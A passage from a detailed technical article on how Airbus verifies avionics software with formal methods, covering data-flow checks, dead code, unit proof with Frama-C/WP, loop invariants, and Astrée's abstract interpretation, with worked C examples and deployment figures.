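    if (x < lo) return lo;
    if (x > hi) return hi;
    return x;
}
```

Here `gain` is a global variable that another part of the control software uses. The function still returns the right value in all three cases, so a proof that covers only the return value succeeds. Unit tests that check only the return value also pass, and they reach full structural coverage because the extra line runs in every test.

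*Fan-C, a Frama-C plug-in for data flow verification*, a 2012 paper by Cuoq, Delmas and colleagues from Airbus and its partners, gives a similar example of a function that should set one variable to zero but also increments another. They argue that any functional verification, by test or proof, needs a prior check that the code has exactly the inputs and outputs in its requirements. DO-178B already asked for a comparison of the code with the designed data flow, but reviewers usually did it by hand, which the paper calls costly and error-prone.

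A tool can do the same job. The designer declares that the limiter reads `x`, `lo` and `hi` and produces only its result. The tool works out which variables the code can read and write, finds `gain` among them and reports the difference. In SPARK, the designer writes this declaration in the `Depends` part of the contract. Dassault specified its data flows in the design model and relied on a qualified code generator to add no others.

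The check can miss two kinds of error. It shows which variables a function may change, but not whether their new values are right. If the designer had declared `gain` as an output, the tool would accept `gain = 0;`, and only a requirement about the value of `gain` could expose the error. Like Airbus's unit proof, the analyses behind Fan-C also rely on other checks to find run-time errors, so they could miss a change to `gain` caused by a write past the end of an array.

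### Extraneous code

If code that no requirement asks for can run and affects an output, the other activities already expose it. Suppose someone adds `if (x == 17) return 0;` to the top of a limiter with limits of −30 and 30. Testers working from the requirements would probably never try 17, so they would learn of the line only from the gap in structural coverage. A proof covers every input, and this one fails because the contract requires an output of 17 for an input of 17.

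A line that can never run is harder to find by these means. Suppose the programmer adds a precaution against reversed limits, but in the wrong place:

```c
int limit(int x, int lo, int hi) {
    if (x < lo) return lo;
    if (x > hi) return hi;
    if (lo > hi) return 0;
    return x;
}
```

An execution reaches the third `if` only when `x` is at least `lo` and at most `hi`. In that case `lo` cannot exceed `hi`, so `return 0;` never runs. The proof still succeeds because it only has to show that every possible execution gives the right result. The completeness check examines the contract, which has not changed, and the data-flow check finds no new variable. Structural coverage would have revealed the line, since no test could execute it, but in a proved function only a review is relied on to find it.

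A line that cannot run can show that somebody misunderstood the program. Here, the programmer evidently wanted reversed limits to give 0, but with `lo` at 10, `hi` at 0 and a command of 5, the function returns 10 at its first line. A reviewer who notices the dead line would ask whether reversed limits can occur and what the function should do about them. A later change to the code could also make the line reachable.

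Moy and Ledinot quote the published supplement as requiring "review or analysis (other than formal)" for extraneous code. They add that the effort this takes depends mainly on how much confidence the other three activities have given. At Airbus, someone independent of the programmer reads the source code specifically to look for unreachable parts.

#### Does computability theory rule out a formal analysis?

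The supplement's exclusion is odd, since formal analysis can find some dead code. For example, a prover could easily show that `lo > hi` is never true at the third `if`. Moy and Ledinot justify the exclusion with computability theory, the study of what algorithms can decide. They argue that any practical tool will miss some extraneous code. They regard such a tool as unsound, and the standard does not allow unsound tools.

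The theory supports part of this argument. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether a given line will run. If the line comes after a long calculation, the algorithm would have to determine whether the calculation ever ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do so in every case.

However, a tool can catch every dead line if it is allowed to report some live ones as well. For each line, it could search for an input that makes the line run, and report the line if it found none. No input can make a dead line run, so the tool would report all of them. In the limiter, it would quickly find inputs for the three useful `return` statements and report `return 0;`. In a large program, some of the reported lines would be live code that is hard to reach, and an engineer would have to examine them.

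Moy and Ledinot anticipate this reply by limiting their claim to tools without so many false alarms as to be "useless in practice". But how many false alarms a tool would raise on avionics software is an empirical question that computability theory cannot settle, and the article gives no measurements. The same theoretical limit applies to run-time errors, since no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever divide by zero. Yet the article describes Astrée, an analyser that checks for such errors, as a success. Its developers made it practical by designing it for a restricted kind of software, and someone might do the same for unreachable code.

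A better reason to keep the review is that whether code is extraneous depends on its purpose as well as on whether it can run. A tool may show that a branch never runs in the present configuration, but not whether the branch is a leftover or an option for another customer's aircraft. Someone has to compare the code with the requirements and the plans for its use. That justifies requiring a review, but not refusing credit for a sound analysis that does part of the work. Reviewers can use a tool's warnings to decide where to look.

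### Why the added objective is in Table FM.A-7

Table FM.A-7 contains these replacements for structural coverage. It also contains objective FM 10, which requires the formal method to be correctly defined, justified and appropriate. The placement of FM 10 puzzled some users. Tables FM.A-3 to FM.A-5 each contain extra objectives about the formal work, but Table FM.A-6 has none.

The Forum for Aeronautical Software addressed this question in its 2020 paper, FTP1037, using the core standard's division between Tables A-6 and A-7. Replacing testing with proof does not change the objectives for the executable in Table A-6, but it changes how the team must justify its verification, which Table A-7 covers. FM 10 therefore belongs in Table FM.A-7, and it applies whenever a team uses formal methods to verify the executable against high-level or low-level requirements.

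Whether the team tests or proves the limiter, the binary must return the right value in all three cases. A team that tests it must also meet the structural coverage objectives for its level, while a team that proves it must carry out the four replacement activities, justify the method and show property preservation. An applicant who looked only at Table FM.A-6 would therefore underestimate the work a proof requires.

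### Programs that mix proof and testing

When a team proves some functions and tests others, it has to show that it has left none unverified. Airbus chooses between proof and testing for each function and records the choices in a configuration file. According to Brahmi and colleagues, this file ensures that every function is either proved or has tests that meet the applicable structural coverage criterion. For example, a limiter written in C could be proved, while an assembly routine in the same program could be tested to MC/DC.

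Calls between proved and tested functions need particular care. Suppose the team tests the limiter and proves a function that calls it. The proof relies on the limiter's contract holding for every input, but the tests have tried only a few. If the limiter lets 31 through, a proof that the command never exceeds 30 rests on a false premise. The tests should at least check the same contract that the proof uses. In SPARK, the compiler can turn contracts into checks that run during the tests. Airbus generates both the prover's contract and the tests' pass-or-fail condition from one formal requirement.

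If the team instead proves the limiter and tests its caller, the weak point is the precondition. The proof covers only calls in which `lo` does not exceed `hi`. Tests of the caller check that condition only for the runs they include, so someone has to establish it for the remaining calls. Brahmi and colleagues report that Airbus still checked some preconditions in reviews, and they propose replacing those reviews with static analysis.

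A proved function may still need structural coverage analysis. Under the draft that Brown and colleagues describe, a team had to use this analysis if it could not show that its requirements were complete. If the limiter's contract required only a result between `lo` and `hi`, the team could prove that property and keep the proof as evidence for it, but would still have to test the function and measure the coverage.

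## How does Airbus prove C functions instead of unit testing them?

In Airbus's older process, a designer described each function in informal pseudo-code, down to individual calls and hardware accesses. A tester used this description to work out inputs and expected outputs by hand, and ran the function on the target hardware. A colleague reviewed the tests. Brahmi and colleagues reported in 2018 that verification accounted for about 70% of the cost of software developed this way, and that the share was still growing.

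Unit proof replaces unit tests with a proof that the C function meets its contract. Once engineers have proved a function, they can also skip the review that compares its source code with the low-level requirements.

### From the first experiments to the A350

The technique began with Caveat, a tool that the CEA developed for proving properties of C programs. The CEA is the French atomic energy commission, which also runs a large software laboratory. In *Applying Formal Proof Techniques to Avionics Software*, Randimbivololona, Souyris and colleagues (1999) describe three trials on real avionics code. They wanted ordinary software developers to be able to use the tool and proofs to replace the most tedious tests, since adding proofs on top of the tests would save nothing.

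The first trial used a piece of logic with 32 inputs and ten outputs, where at least one output had to be on at any time. Caveat proved this property for every combination of inputs, whereas a tester would face about 4.3 billion combinations even if each input could only be on or off.

The second trial used a function that checked files before the computer loaded them from a floppy disk. The engineers wrote 20 properties, such as "if the file name is longer than 49 characters, stop loading", and Caveat proved them all. The engineers estimated that this took around 20% less time than unit testing.

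In the third example, a function converted some bits of a hardware status register into a code. Engineers normally verified such functions on the real hardware late in the project, but the proof needed no hardware. The team concluded that a software engineer could start doing proofs after a week's training, and aimed for operational use in 2001. The three examples covered quite different kinds of code, but they were chosen by the people promoting the tool and could not show how it would perform on a whole program.

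Airbus then chose a critical application of the A380. *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, 2006) reports that unit proof changed only the detailed design and unit verification steps of the development process. The paper calls unit proof competitive "for a certain category of software". That category was fairly small at first. *Proving Temporal Properties at Code Level for Basic Operators of Control/Command Programs* (Baudin, Delmas and colleagues) mentions a 30,000-line subset that Airbus had been proving for several years, while a complete avionics program could reach 500,000 lines. Airbus later used unit proof on parts of the A400M and A350 software as well.

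Sources differ on when Airbus introduced proof. Souyris and colleagues put the first industrial use in 2002. In the talk *From 80% to 99%*, CEA researcher Correnson (2017) dates the replacement of unit tests to 2005 and production use on the A380 to 2008. The A380 was already carrying passengers in 2007, so the work must have begun before 2008. The three dates probably mark different stages of the introduction.

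DO-178B had no objectives that a proof could satisfy in place of a unit test, so Airbus presented unit proof as an alternative method and worked with the authorities to get it authorised. The hardest question was coverage. According to Souyris and colleagues, Airbus argued that its properties described everything each function does, and supported this with reviews and further proofs.

### Calculating a weakest precondition

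Caveat and its successor both use a method that C. A. R. Hoare introduced in 1969 and Edsger Dijkstra developed in the 1970s. It starts from the required result and works backwards through the program, one statement at a time, to calculate the weakest precondition. This condition is true for exactly those starting values from which the program, if it finishes, produces the required result.

Take this three-line program:

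```c
y = x + 5;
if (y > 30) y = 30;
out = 2 * y;
```

Its contract has the precondition that `x` lies between 0 and 100, and the postcondition that `out` lies between 0 and 60.

1. The last line sets `out` to `2 * y`. The postcondition therefore holds afterwards if `2 * y` lies between 0 and 60 beforehand, which means that `y` lies between 0 and 30.
2. The second line has two routes. If `y` is greater than 30, the line sets it to 30, which is in range. If `y` is 30 or less, it keeps its value and must be at least 0. Taken together, the routes leave one condition, `y >= 0`.
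3. The first line sets `y` to `x + 5`, so the condition becomes `x + 5 >= 0`, or `x >= -5`.

This leaves a theorem, called a proof obligation, that contains no program code: if `x` lies between 0 and 100, then `x` is at least −5. A solver proves this immediately. If the contract had allowed `x` to be −10, that value would be a counterexample, because the program would set `out` to −10, which is less than −5.

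In general, writing *wp(S, Q)* for the weakest precondition of statement *S* and postcondition *Q*, the rules are:

- *wp(v = e, Q)* is *Q* with *e* in place of *v*.
- *wp(S; T, Q)* is *wp(S, wp(T, Q))*.
- *wp(if (c) S, Q)* is "if *c* then *wp(S, Q)*, and if not *c* then *Q*".

A program can have millions of paths through its `if` statements, but these rules turn them all into formulas without running any of them.

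The condition that the program finishes matters because a function stuck in an endless loop never returns a wrong result, so it satisfies any postcondition. Airbus also computes an upper bound on the execution time of each task, which should expose such a loop, since no finite bound exists for it. The calculation above treats `x + 5` as ordinary arithmetic, which ignores overflow. The precondition happens to rule overflow out here, but in general Airbus uses Astrée, its analyser for run-time errors, to check for it.

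### Replacing Caveat

By 2010 Caveat was becoming obsolete, and Airbus wanted to replace it with the WP plug-in of Frama-C, a newer CEA toolbox for analysing C programs. WP calculates the weakest preconditions and passes the proof obligations to Alt-Ergo, an automatic solver for formulas that combine logic with arithmetic and data structures.

Caveat proved 96% of its obligations automatically, according to Correnson, and Airbus wanted the new tool to do better on a set of 16 existing modules. In the first trials in 2011, the new tool proved less than 50%. For one function, 30 of the 54 obligations were sent to Coq, a proof assistant in which an expert guides each proof by hand, and Airbus did not want its developers to work that way.

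Large formulas caused much of the trouble. A solver that can prove B from A may fail when it is also given a hundred irrelevant facts, and a long C function generates many of these. The CEA wrote a component called Qed that simplifies each formula and discards what it can before passing it to Alt-Ergo. Three CEA researchers then went through the modules one by one and fixed whatever was blocking the proofs.

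Correnson gives the share of proof obligations that the tool proved automatically in each of 15 modules. The unweighted average was about 83% in 2012, 96% in 2014 and 98% in 2016. The module with the lowest rate in 2012 rose from 35% to 95% and then 100%. With some interactive help, engineers could prove at least 99% of the obligations in all but one module by 2016. These rates are probably a little higher than the tool would achieve on other code, because the CEA had spent years tuning it on these modules.

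An engineer has to spend time on every obligation the solver cannot prove, but a low automation rate does not make the finished proofs less trustworthy. The new tool also removed a manual check. Caveat assumed that certain pointers never refer to the same variable, and reviewers had to confirm this. The new tool makes this assumption explicit.

### A DMA driver, from contract to proof

In the current process, a designer first declares the modules, functions, variables and hardware registers in an architecture language called CoDDA. The designer then writes each function's contract in DCSL, another of Airbus's own languages. A compiler translates the contract into ACSL, Frama-C's specification language. Engineers using the earlier proof tools had to write ACSL by hand. WP then generates proof obligations from the code and its contract, and Alt-Ergo tries to prove them. If Alt-Ergo can't prove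 an obligation, an engineer breaks it into smaller pieces in an interactive editor, and the tool saves those steps and repeats them the next time.

Brahmi and colleagues work through the process with part of a real driver for direct memory access (DMA), in which separate hardware copies data instead of the processor. The function, whose contract appeared above as an example of complete and disjoint cases, reads a busy bit and an error bit from a status register. Its three behaviours report "busy", an error or success.

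With shortened names, the C code is:

```c
int check_transfer_status(struct dma *channel) {
    int code = OK;
    unsigned int status = channel->SR;

    if (status & 0x4)
        code = BUSY;
    else if (status & 0x10)
        code = ERROR_TRANSFER;

    return code;
}
```

The numbers 0x4 and 0x10 are masks. In binary they are 00100 and 10000, and the operator `&` keeps only the bit that the mask selects. The result is zero if that bit is off and non-zero if it is on, and C treats any non-zero value as true. The four combinations of the two bits lead to these results:

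| Busy bit | Error bit | `status & 0x4` | `status & 0x10` | Return code | Behaviour in the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | `OK` | Success |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0x10 | `ERROR_TRANSFER` | Error |
| 1 | 0 | 0x4 | Not computed | `BUSY` | Busy |
| 1 | 1 | 0x4 | Not computed | `BUSY` | Busy |

To prove the error behaviour, WP starts from the requirement that `code` equals `ERROR_TRANSFER` at the end. It works backwards through the two `if` statements to get the condition that `status & 0x4` is zero and `status & 0x10` is not. The contract assumes the same condition for the error behaviour, so the obligation is trivially true. The proofs of the other two behaviours work the same way, and Frama-C/WP proved the whole function automatically.

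The proof also covers the 30 other bits of the register, which a tester might leave at zero. Suppose the programmer had typed the mask as 0xC instead of 0x4, selecting both the busy bit and the unused bit next to it. Tests of the four combinations with every other bit at zero would all pass. But if the hardware ever set the unused bit, the function would report an idle channel as busy. A proof attempt would fail because it covers that case.

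The proof can still succeed if the design itself is wrong. The designer copies each bit's position from the hardware's data sheet into the architecture description, and the compiler derives the contract's masks from that description. If the designer misread the data sheet and the programmer followed the design, the proof would succeed with the wrong bit. Somebody would have to notice the mistake in a review or when running the driver on the real device.

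#### Why the contract counts register reads

The contract has one more requirement, which applies to all three behaviours: the function must read the status register exactly once. A register can change by itself between two reads, so two reads can give a combination of bits that never existed. Suppose the programmer had fetched the bits separately:

```c
error = channel->SR & 0x10;
busy  = channel->SR & 0x4;
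```

At the first read, the transfer is still running without an error, so `error` is zero. The transfer then fails. At the second read, the channel is no longer busy, so `busy` is also zero and the function reports success. A test would reveal this only if the transfer failed between the two reads.

An ordinary contract compares the state before a function with the state afterwards, so it cannot describe a sequence of register accesses. Airbus therefore has Frama-C replace each access to a register with a call to a small artificial function, which adds the access to a list and returns an unconstrained value. After the DMA function, the list must contain exactly one read of the status register. The version with two reads violates this requirement. It also fails the proof of its return code, because the prover treats the two values as unrelated.

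In the simplest form, each register has its own artificial function, but this works only for registers that the program declares as simple global variables. The DMA function receives its channel through a pointer, so the compiler has to use a more general form that looks up each access by address. This form makes proofs harder to automate, and the compiler uses it only when necessary.

Airbus could verify some register accesses only in integration tests before unit proof covered them. Now it verifies them function by function, with a proof or on simulated hardware. Tools generated 78% of the design, code and verification data for the module that contains this function, and people wrote the rest.

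### Functions that call other functions

If a function calls the limiter from the previous section and stores the result in `command`, a SPARK proof of that function would assume that the limiter meets its contract. Airbus deliberately gives its prover less information. The DCSL compiler replaces the limiter with a stub, a declaration without any code, and WP accepts the stub's stated effects without proof. The stub counts the calls, records each call's arguments and returns an unknown value.

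With this stub, WP can prove that the caller uses the limiter once, passes it the right arguments and stores the value it returns. WP cannot prove that `command` never exceeds 30, because the stub doesn't limit that value. The design follows how Airbus writes low-level requirements, which specify what a function calls and with which values, but not what the called function does with them.

This keeps each proof small and independent. If an engineer corrects the limiter without changing its interface, the proofs of its callers remain valid. But unit proof doesn't cover a function and its caller together, so it can miss a wrong assumption about the called function.

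In 2009, Souyris and colleagues were studying a remedy they called integration proof. Engineers would take a function together with everything it calls, directly or indirectly, and prove that the function meets its requirements, using the actual behaviour of all that code. Each group of functions had to be much smaller than a whole program, or the solver would no longer prove most obligations automatically. It was also unclear what coverage argument would satisfy the authorities. The process that Brahmi and colleagues described in 2018 still relied on integration tests.

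The stub changes only the outputs in its declaration, so a separate data-flow check has to establish that the real function also changes only those outputs. By 2020, Airbus listed checking preconditions, which reviewers had partly done by hand, as one of the tasks of its Astrée tool chain.

### Loops

The backward calculation needs help with a loop, because it cannot know how many times to go round. Baudin and colleagues illustrate the solution with a function that divides `a` by `b` through repeated subtraction. An equivalent version is:

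```c
void divide(int *q, int *r, int a, int b) {
    *r = a;
    *q = 0;
    while (*r >= b) {
        *r -= b;
        *q += 1;
    }
}
```

The precondition is that `b` is positive and `a` is at least `b`. At the end, `q` should hold the quotient and `r` the remainder. For 17 divided by 5, the pair (`q`, `r`) goes from (0, 17) to (1, 12), (2, 7) and (3, 2).

The equation `a = b*q + r` holds before and after every pass through the loop, which makes it a loop invariant. The prover establishes it by induction. At the start, `q` is 0 and `r` is `a`, so the equation holds. Each pass adds 1 to `q` and subtracts `b` from `r`, and `b*(q+1) + (r-b)` equals `b*q + r`, so if the equation holds before a pass, it holds afterwards. The loop stops only when `r` is less than `b`. Together, the invariant and this stopping condition imply the postcondition, however many passes the loop made.

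An engineer has to find the loop invariant, and no algorithm can find one for every loop. Frama-C/WP can sometimes avoid needing an invariant by writing out each pass through the loop separately, but according to Airbus this usually fails. Most loops in avionics software do something simple, such as clearing or searching an array, and Airbus keeps a library of several hundred templates for its engineers to adapt. A wrong invariant only wastes time, because WP has to prove an invariant before using it.

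The contract in this small example also omits the requirement that `r` is at least zero. It requires that `r` is less than `b` and that `a = b*q + r`, so for 17 divided by 5, a quotient of 4 with remainder −3 satisfies it. The code shown never returns that answer, but code that did could also be proved to meet the contract.

The proof also assumes that the pointers `q` and `r` point to different memory locations. If a caller passed the same variable for both, setting the quotient to 0 would erase the number to be divided, and dividing 17 by 5 would give 0 for both the quotient and the remainder. Airbus now uses Astrée to confirm that the assumption holds.

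#### Functions that remember earlier inputs

Loop invariants can also describe behaviour over time. Baudin and colleagues used Caveat on an operator that switches its output on only after its input has been on for a set number of clock ticks, so that a brief flicker has no effect:

```c
if (input) count++;
else count = 0;
output = (count > delay);
```

The requirement depends on past inputs, but a contract covers only one call. The engineers therefore wrapped the operator in an endless loop, with one pass per tick, and stored all the inputs in an array. Their invariant was that `count` equals the number of consecutive ticks the input has been on. With this invariant and some interactive work, they proved that the output was correct at every tick.

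That proof assumes no run-time error occurs, but the code contains one. If the input stays on, `count` keeps growing. At 100 ticks a second, a 32-bit counter would overflow after about 248 days. On most processors it would then become negative, and the output would switch off while the input was still on. Crews normally shut the computers down long before that, but the theorem does not account for that. According to the paper, run-time errors are among the method's limits, and other tools are needed to find them.

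### Functions that Airbus still tests

Unit proof works only for C, so Airbus tests everything written in assembly language. It also tests C functions that the prover cannot handle, such as some that follow linked lists, in which each item holds the address of the next. Caveat barely supported floating-point arithmetic. The current process uses a separate analyser, Fluctuat, to show that rounding errors are small, so the prover can treat the values as exact real numbers.

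Engineers can switch a function from proof to test, or back, without changing the design. The DCSL compiler translates the function's contract into ACSL for a proof, or into a C program that checks whether each test has passed. For tests, it also generates a form where the tester enters the input values. The tools then run the function on a simulated computer or a real board. If a test fails, a debugger can stop at the condition that was false.

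This freedom restricts what a contract can contain, because a running program has to be able to evaluate it. A designer can write "for every element from 0 to 99", which a test can check one element at a time, but not "for every integer". The 2018 version also excluded "always" and "eventually", since no test lasts long enough to check them. Airbus accepted these limits so that each contract would work for both testing and proof.

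### Results up to 2019

In 2018, Airbus was using the new process on two medium-sized projects. Engineers could prove about 90% of the implementation, and about 90% of those proofs were automatic once they had written the loop invariants. Brahmi and colleagues had no firm productivity measurements yet, but they were confident of a 50% gain in design and unit verification. Airbus had not met its original goal of cutting the costs of that work by 75%.

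Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues (2020), in *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering*, give an interim count from September 2019, after two years of use. About 60 developers had worked on three new products:

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| C functions | 3,315 | |
| C functions proved | about 3,265 | 98.5% of C functions |
| C functions tested | about 50 | 1.5% of C functions |
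| C functions needing loop invariants | 336 | 10% of C functions |
| C functions needing interactive proof | 75 | 2.3% of C functions |
| Assembly routines | 230 | about 6.5% of all routines |

The slides give the last share as 0.65%, but 230 of 3,545 routines is about 6.5%, so someone probably misplaced a decimal point. If the assembly routines count, Airbus had proved about 92% of all routines, close to the 2018 figure of 90% of the implementation. The apparent jump from 90% to 98.5% may therefore come largely from leaving assembly out.

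Even so, proof had become the normal way to verify a C function at Airbus. At least 2,850 of the functions needed neither a loop invariant nor interactive work. The authority had accepted the plans for the new products, the projects were on schedule, and Airbus had made the process mandatory for all new avionics software it develops in-house. These appear to be the latest deployment figures Airbus has published.

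There is less evidence on cost. The 2020 account reports that Airbus saw the benefits it expected, but gives no figures for money or hours. Moy and Ledinot attribute the savings mainly to maintenance, because the tools can rerun the proofs after a change, while a tester may have to rework the tests by hand. That is plausible, and a company is unlikely to mandate a method that keeps losing it money. But all these accounts come from Airbus and its partners, and none compares the cost of proving a complete program with the cost of testing the same program.

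The developers also complained that DCSL lacked some operators they needed, and that they had to learn ACSL, "yet another language", just to write loop invariants, since the compiler handled it everywhere else. Testers still had to choose input values themselves. Each developer took a 12-day course before starting, whereas a week had seemed enough for Caveat in 1999. Even so, some struggled to turn prose requirements into a formal design. Airbus planned to let developers write invariants in DCSL and to have a tool suggest some of the test cases.

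Airbus noticed two habits that could weaken the proofs. Some developers split their software into too many small functions. Small functions are easier to prove, but splitting moves more of the program's logic into the calls between functions, where unit proof establishes the least. Others wrote the code first and the contract afterwards. A contract copied from the code will agree with it even where the code is wrong. The risk is greatest for functions like the DMA example, whose contract and code have almost the same structure. In response, Brahmi and colleagues proposed stricter process checks and better review checklists.

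## What does Airbus establish with abstract interpretation?

Airbus uses five tools based on abstract interpretation: Astrée for run-time errors, Fluctuat for rounding errors, Fan-C for data flow, aiT for execution time and StackAnalyzer for stack memory. Unit proof covers one C function at a time. It assumes that no run-time error occurs and does not show a task's execution time, memory use or rounding error. Most of these properties concern the whole program, which can have hundreds of thousands of lines, so Airbus wants analyses that work without an engineer guiding each step.

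### How an analyser produces a false alarm

Suppose a program computes `y = 100 / (x*x + 1);`, where `x` is a whole number from −10 to 10. An analyser that tracks only intervals multiplies two intervals by multiplying their endpoints and taking the smallest and largest products. It therefore calculates that `x*x` lies between −100 and 100, and `x*x + 1` between −99 and 101. That range includes zero, so the analyser reports a possible division by zero.

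The alarm is false, because a square is never negative. The analyser treated the two factors as unrelated numbers, as if one could be −10 while the other was 10. With an added rule for squares, it would put `x*x` between 0 and 100 and the divisor between 1 and 101, so it would raise no alarm.

If the programmer had typed `x*x - 1`, the value 1 would cause a real division by zero. Both versions of the analyser are sound, so both would report it. Soundness alone does not make an analyser useful, because one that put an alarm on every line would also be sound.

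An `if` statement can also cost precision:

```c
if (x < 0) s = -1; else s = 1;
y = 100 / s;
```

The analyser follows both branches and then merges the results into one range. The smallest range that contains −1 and 1 also contains 0, so the analyser raises a false alarm about division by zero. It could keep the two cases apart until after the division, but each `if` treated this way can double the number of cases, and 30 of them could produce more than a billion, so its designers have to choose where the extra work is worthwhile.

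Loops need a different shortcut, because the main loop of a flight computer runs for hours. In `i = 0; while (i < 10) i = i + 1;`, the range of `i` grows from 0 alone to 0–1 after one pass and to 0–2 after two. Instead of following every pass, the analyser can use widening, described by Miné and Delmas (2015) in *Towards an Industrial Use of Sound Static Analysis*, to raise a growing bound straight to the largest value the type can hold. It then checks that another pass adds nothing outside the new range. The resulting range, 0 to 2,147,483,647, is correct but would trigger a false overflow alarm if the program later added 1 to `i`. One more pass that takes account of the condition `i < 10` tightens the range to 0–10. The analyser has found a loop invariant by itself, whereas in unit proof an engineer usually has to write one.

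### Tailoring Astrée to control software

Astrée analyses a complete C program for overflows, divisions by zero, out-of-bounds array accesses, invalid pointers and similar errors. According to Souyris and colleagues, Airbus previously relied on coding guidelines, tests and source code reviews to keep these errors out.

Astrée works from the C standard and the standard for floating-point arithmetic. C leaves many details open, so the user also describes how the particular compiler and computer behave. For example, when a signed integer overflows, Astrée reports it and by default continues with the value that wraps around. Some programmers let integers overflow on purpose, so assuming that the program stops there, though simpler, could make the analyser miss more serious errors later in the program. Astrée does not accept programs that use recursion or allocate memory while running, which is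 a small limitation because avionics coding rules forbid both.

Astrée's developers designed it for one family of programs, the flight control software that Airbus generates from SCADE models or their predecessor, SAO. Such a program reads its inputs, computes its outputs and waits for the next clock tick, perhaps 10 milliseconds later. The developers started with a simple interval analyser and ran it on a program from this family. For each false alarm, they identified the missing information about the program that had caused it, then extended the analyser to record that information.

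One such fact is the maximum number of ticks in a flight. The user states it, and Astrée uses it to bound any variable that grows by one per tick. At 100 ticks a second, a 20-hour flight has 7.2 million ticks, so Astrée raises no alarm for the 32-bit counter from the previous section, which would overflow only after 248 days.

Another concerns true-or-false variables. Generated code often tests a condition in one place and acts on it in another:

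```c
ok = (x > 0);
/* many lines later */
if (ok) y = 100 / x;
```

If `x` lies between 0 and 10, a plain interval analyser raises a false alarm because it does not record that `ok` is true only when `x` is positive. Astrée can keep a separate range of `x` for each value of `ok`.

Digital filters, which smooth sensor readings, were harder to analyse. Suppose each output is 1.5 times the previous output, minus 0.7 times the one before that, plus a new input between −1 and 1. Interval analysis bounds the output's size by 1 at the first tick, then by 2.5, 5.45 and 10.9, and the bound keeps growing until the analyser reports an overflow. The real output never exceeds 10, because the two earlier outputs cannot both take their worst values at the same time. The developers added a description that relates successive outputs through a quadratic inequality, which confines each pair to an ellipse.

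These additions help with any program that uses the same patterns. On other software, Astrée remains sound but may be slow or raise many false alarms.

### The 2007 assessment

Souyris and Delmas, in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* (2007), tested whether Airbus's own engineers could do the last part of the tailoring. The control program they analyzed had about 200,000 lines of C and more than 10,000 global variables, and one analysis took about six hours on a PC.

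The first run raised 467 alarms. Adjusting general options for loops reduced this to 327. Many of the remaining alarms came from a function that interpolates between table entries and divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries.

Suppose the table contains 0, 10, 30 and 60. The lower neighbour lies between 0 and 30 and the upper between 10 and 60, so an interval analysis puts their difference between −20 and 60, which includes zero. The actual differences are 10, 20 and 30. The engineers inserted a directive that made Astrée treat each position in the table separately. Many later calculations used the function's results, so this one change reduced the alarms from 327 to 11.

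At least one of the 11 alarms was genuine. A line of code added two constants to get 3,090,427,953 and stored the sum in a signed 32-bit integer, which can hold at most 2,147,483,647. The C standard leaves the result to the compiler. Most compilers do what the programmer probably intended, so the line might never have caused a failure, but it was easy to correct. A user who was not an expert in the tool eventually eliminated every false alarm.

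Getting to zero alarms matters because one alarm can hide another. If `X` lies between 0 and 10 and the program computes `Y = 1/X;` and then `Z = 1/X;`, Astrée reports only the first division. It analyzes the second line only for executions that got past the first, where `X` cannot be zero. An engineer who wrongly dismissed the first alarm would leave both errors in the program. To decide whether an alarm is false, engineers must trace values backwards through the code by hand, which is slow and easy to get wrong.

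The assessment covered one program from the family the developers had designed the tool for. But Airbus later used Astrée more widely, and by 2015 was using it to analyse Level A control programs of up to 650,000 lines.

### Concurrent programs

Many cockpit display and maintenance programs are concurrent, unlike flight control programs, which run their tasks in a fixed order. Their threads share memory, and the operating system can interrupt one thread to run another. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, so testers cannot try every order in a real program. The original Astrée was not sound for concurrent programs. Miné and Delmas tried an extension, AstréeA, on Airbus software.

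AstréeA avoids going through the interleavings. Suppose `n` starts at 1 and `y` at 0, and two threads each repeat one line:

```c
y = 100 / n;             /* thread A */
if (y > 50) n = 0;       /* thread B */
```

In the first round, AstréeA analyses each thread as if it ran alone. Thread A sets `y` to 100, and thread B does nothing because `y` is 0. In the second round, AstréeA takes into account that `y` may be 100, so thread B may set `n` to 0. In the third round, it finds that thread A may then divide by zero, and it raises an alarm. The error is real, but it occurs only when the two threads run together. AstréeA stops when a round produces no new values.

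Miné and Delmas report six analyses:

| Software | Lines of C | Alarms | Lines without alarms | Time | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit display application, 15 threads | 2.1 million | 1,095 | 99.94% | 24 hours | Researchers |
| Similar application for another aircraft, 11 threads | 1.9 million | 8,573 | 99.56% | 154 hours | Airbus engineer |
| Later version of that application | 2.2 million | 10,735 | 99.52% | 160 hours | Airbus engineer |
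| Part of a maintenance application, 7 threads | 31,800 | 865 | 97.28% | 50 minutes | Airbus engineer, with help from the developers |
| Part of a display platform, 4 threads | 33,100 | 932 | 97.18% | 35 hours | Airbus intern |
| Part of an operating system | Not published | Not published | 94.5% | 22 minutes | Researchers |

The percentages make the results look better than they are, because certification requires somebody to show by other means, such as a code review, that each remaining alarm is false. At half an hour each, reviewing 10,735 alarms would take one engineer about three years.

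Miné and Delmas set a target of one alarm per 500 lines of hand-written code and one per 10,000 lines of generated code, and they say it was almost reached. That is generous even for the first application, which had about one alarm per 125 hand-written lines and one per 5,000 generated lines. The later version for the other aircraft had about one per 25 hand-written lines and one per 480 generated lines, roughly 20 times the target rate.

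The first application did better because the researchers had tailored AstréeA to it. Early experiments had produced more than 12,000 alarms. One cause was code that measures elapsed time by subtracting an earlier reading of a shared clock from the current one. The difference cannot be negative if other threads only move the clock forward, so the researchers added a way to record which variables only increase. They also added 2,302 directives to the code. The second application's engineers reused much of this work but had not put the same effort into their own code.

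These analyses also depend on a model of the operating system, which the application calls to start threads, lock data and exchange messages. For the first application, the researchers wrote 3,900 lines of C to represent 66 system calls. If this model, or a model of another thread, omits something that the real system can do, AstréeA may miss an error. The first analyses of the maintenance application raised about 1,300 alarms but failed to reach some of its code, and the engineer had to add missing initialisation to the model. Unreached code raises no alarms, so a short list of alarms may indicate a bad model. AstréeA lists the places it did not reach, which helps engineers find such gaps.

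For the operating system analysis, the researchers had AstréeA consider every possible sequence of system calls with every permitted argument. The application analyses checked that the applications pass only permitted arguments. Together, the two kinds of analysis can cover both the applications and the operating system.

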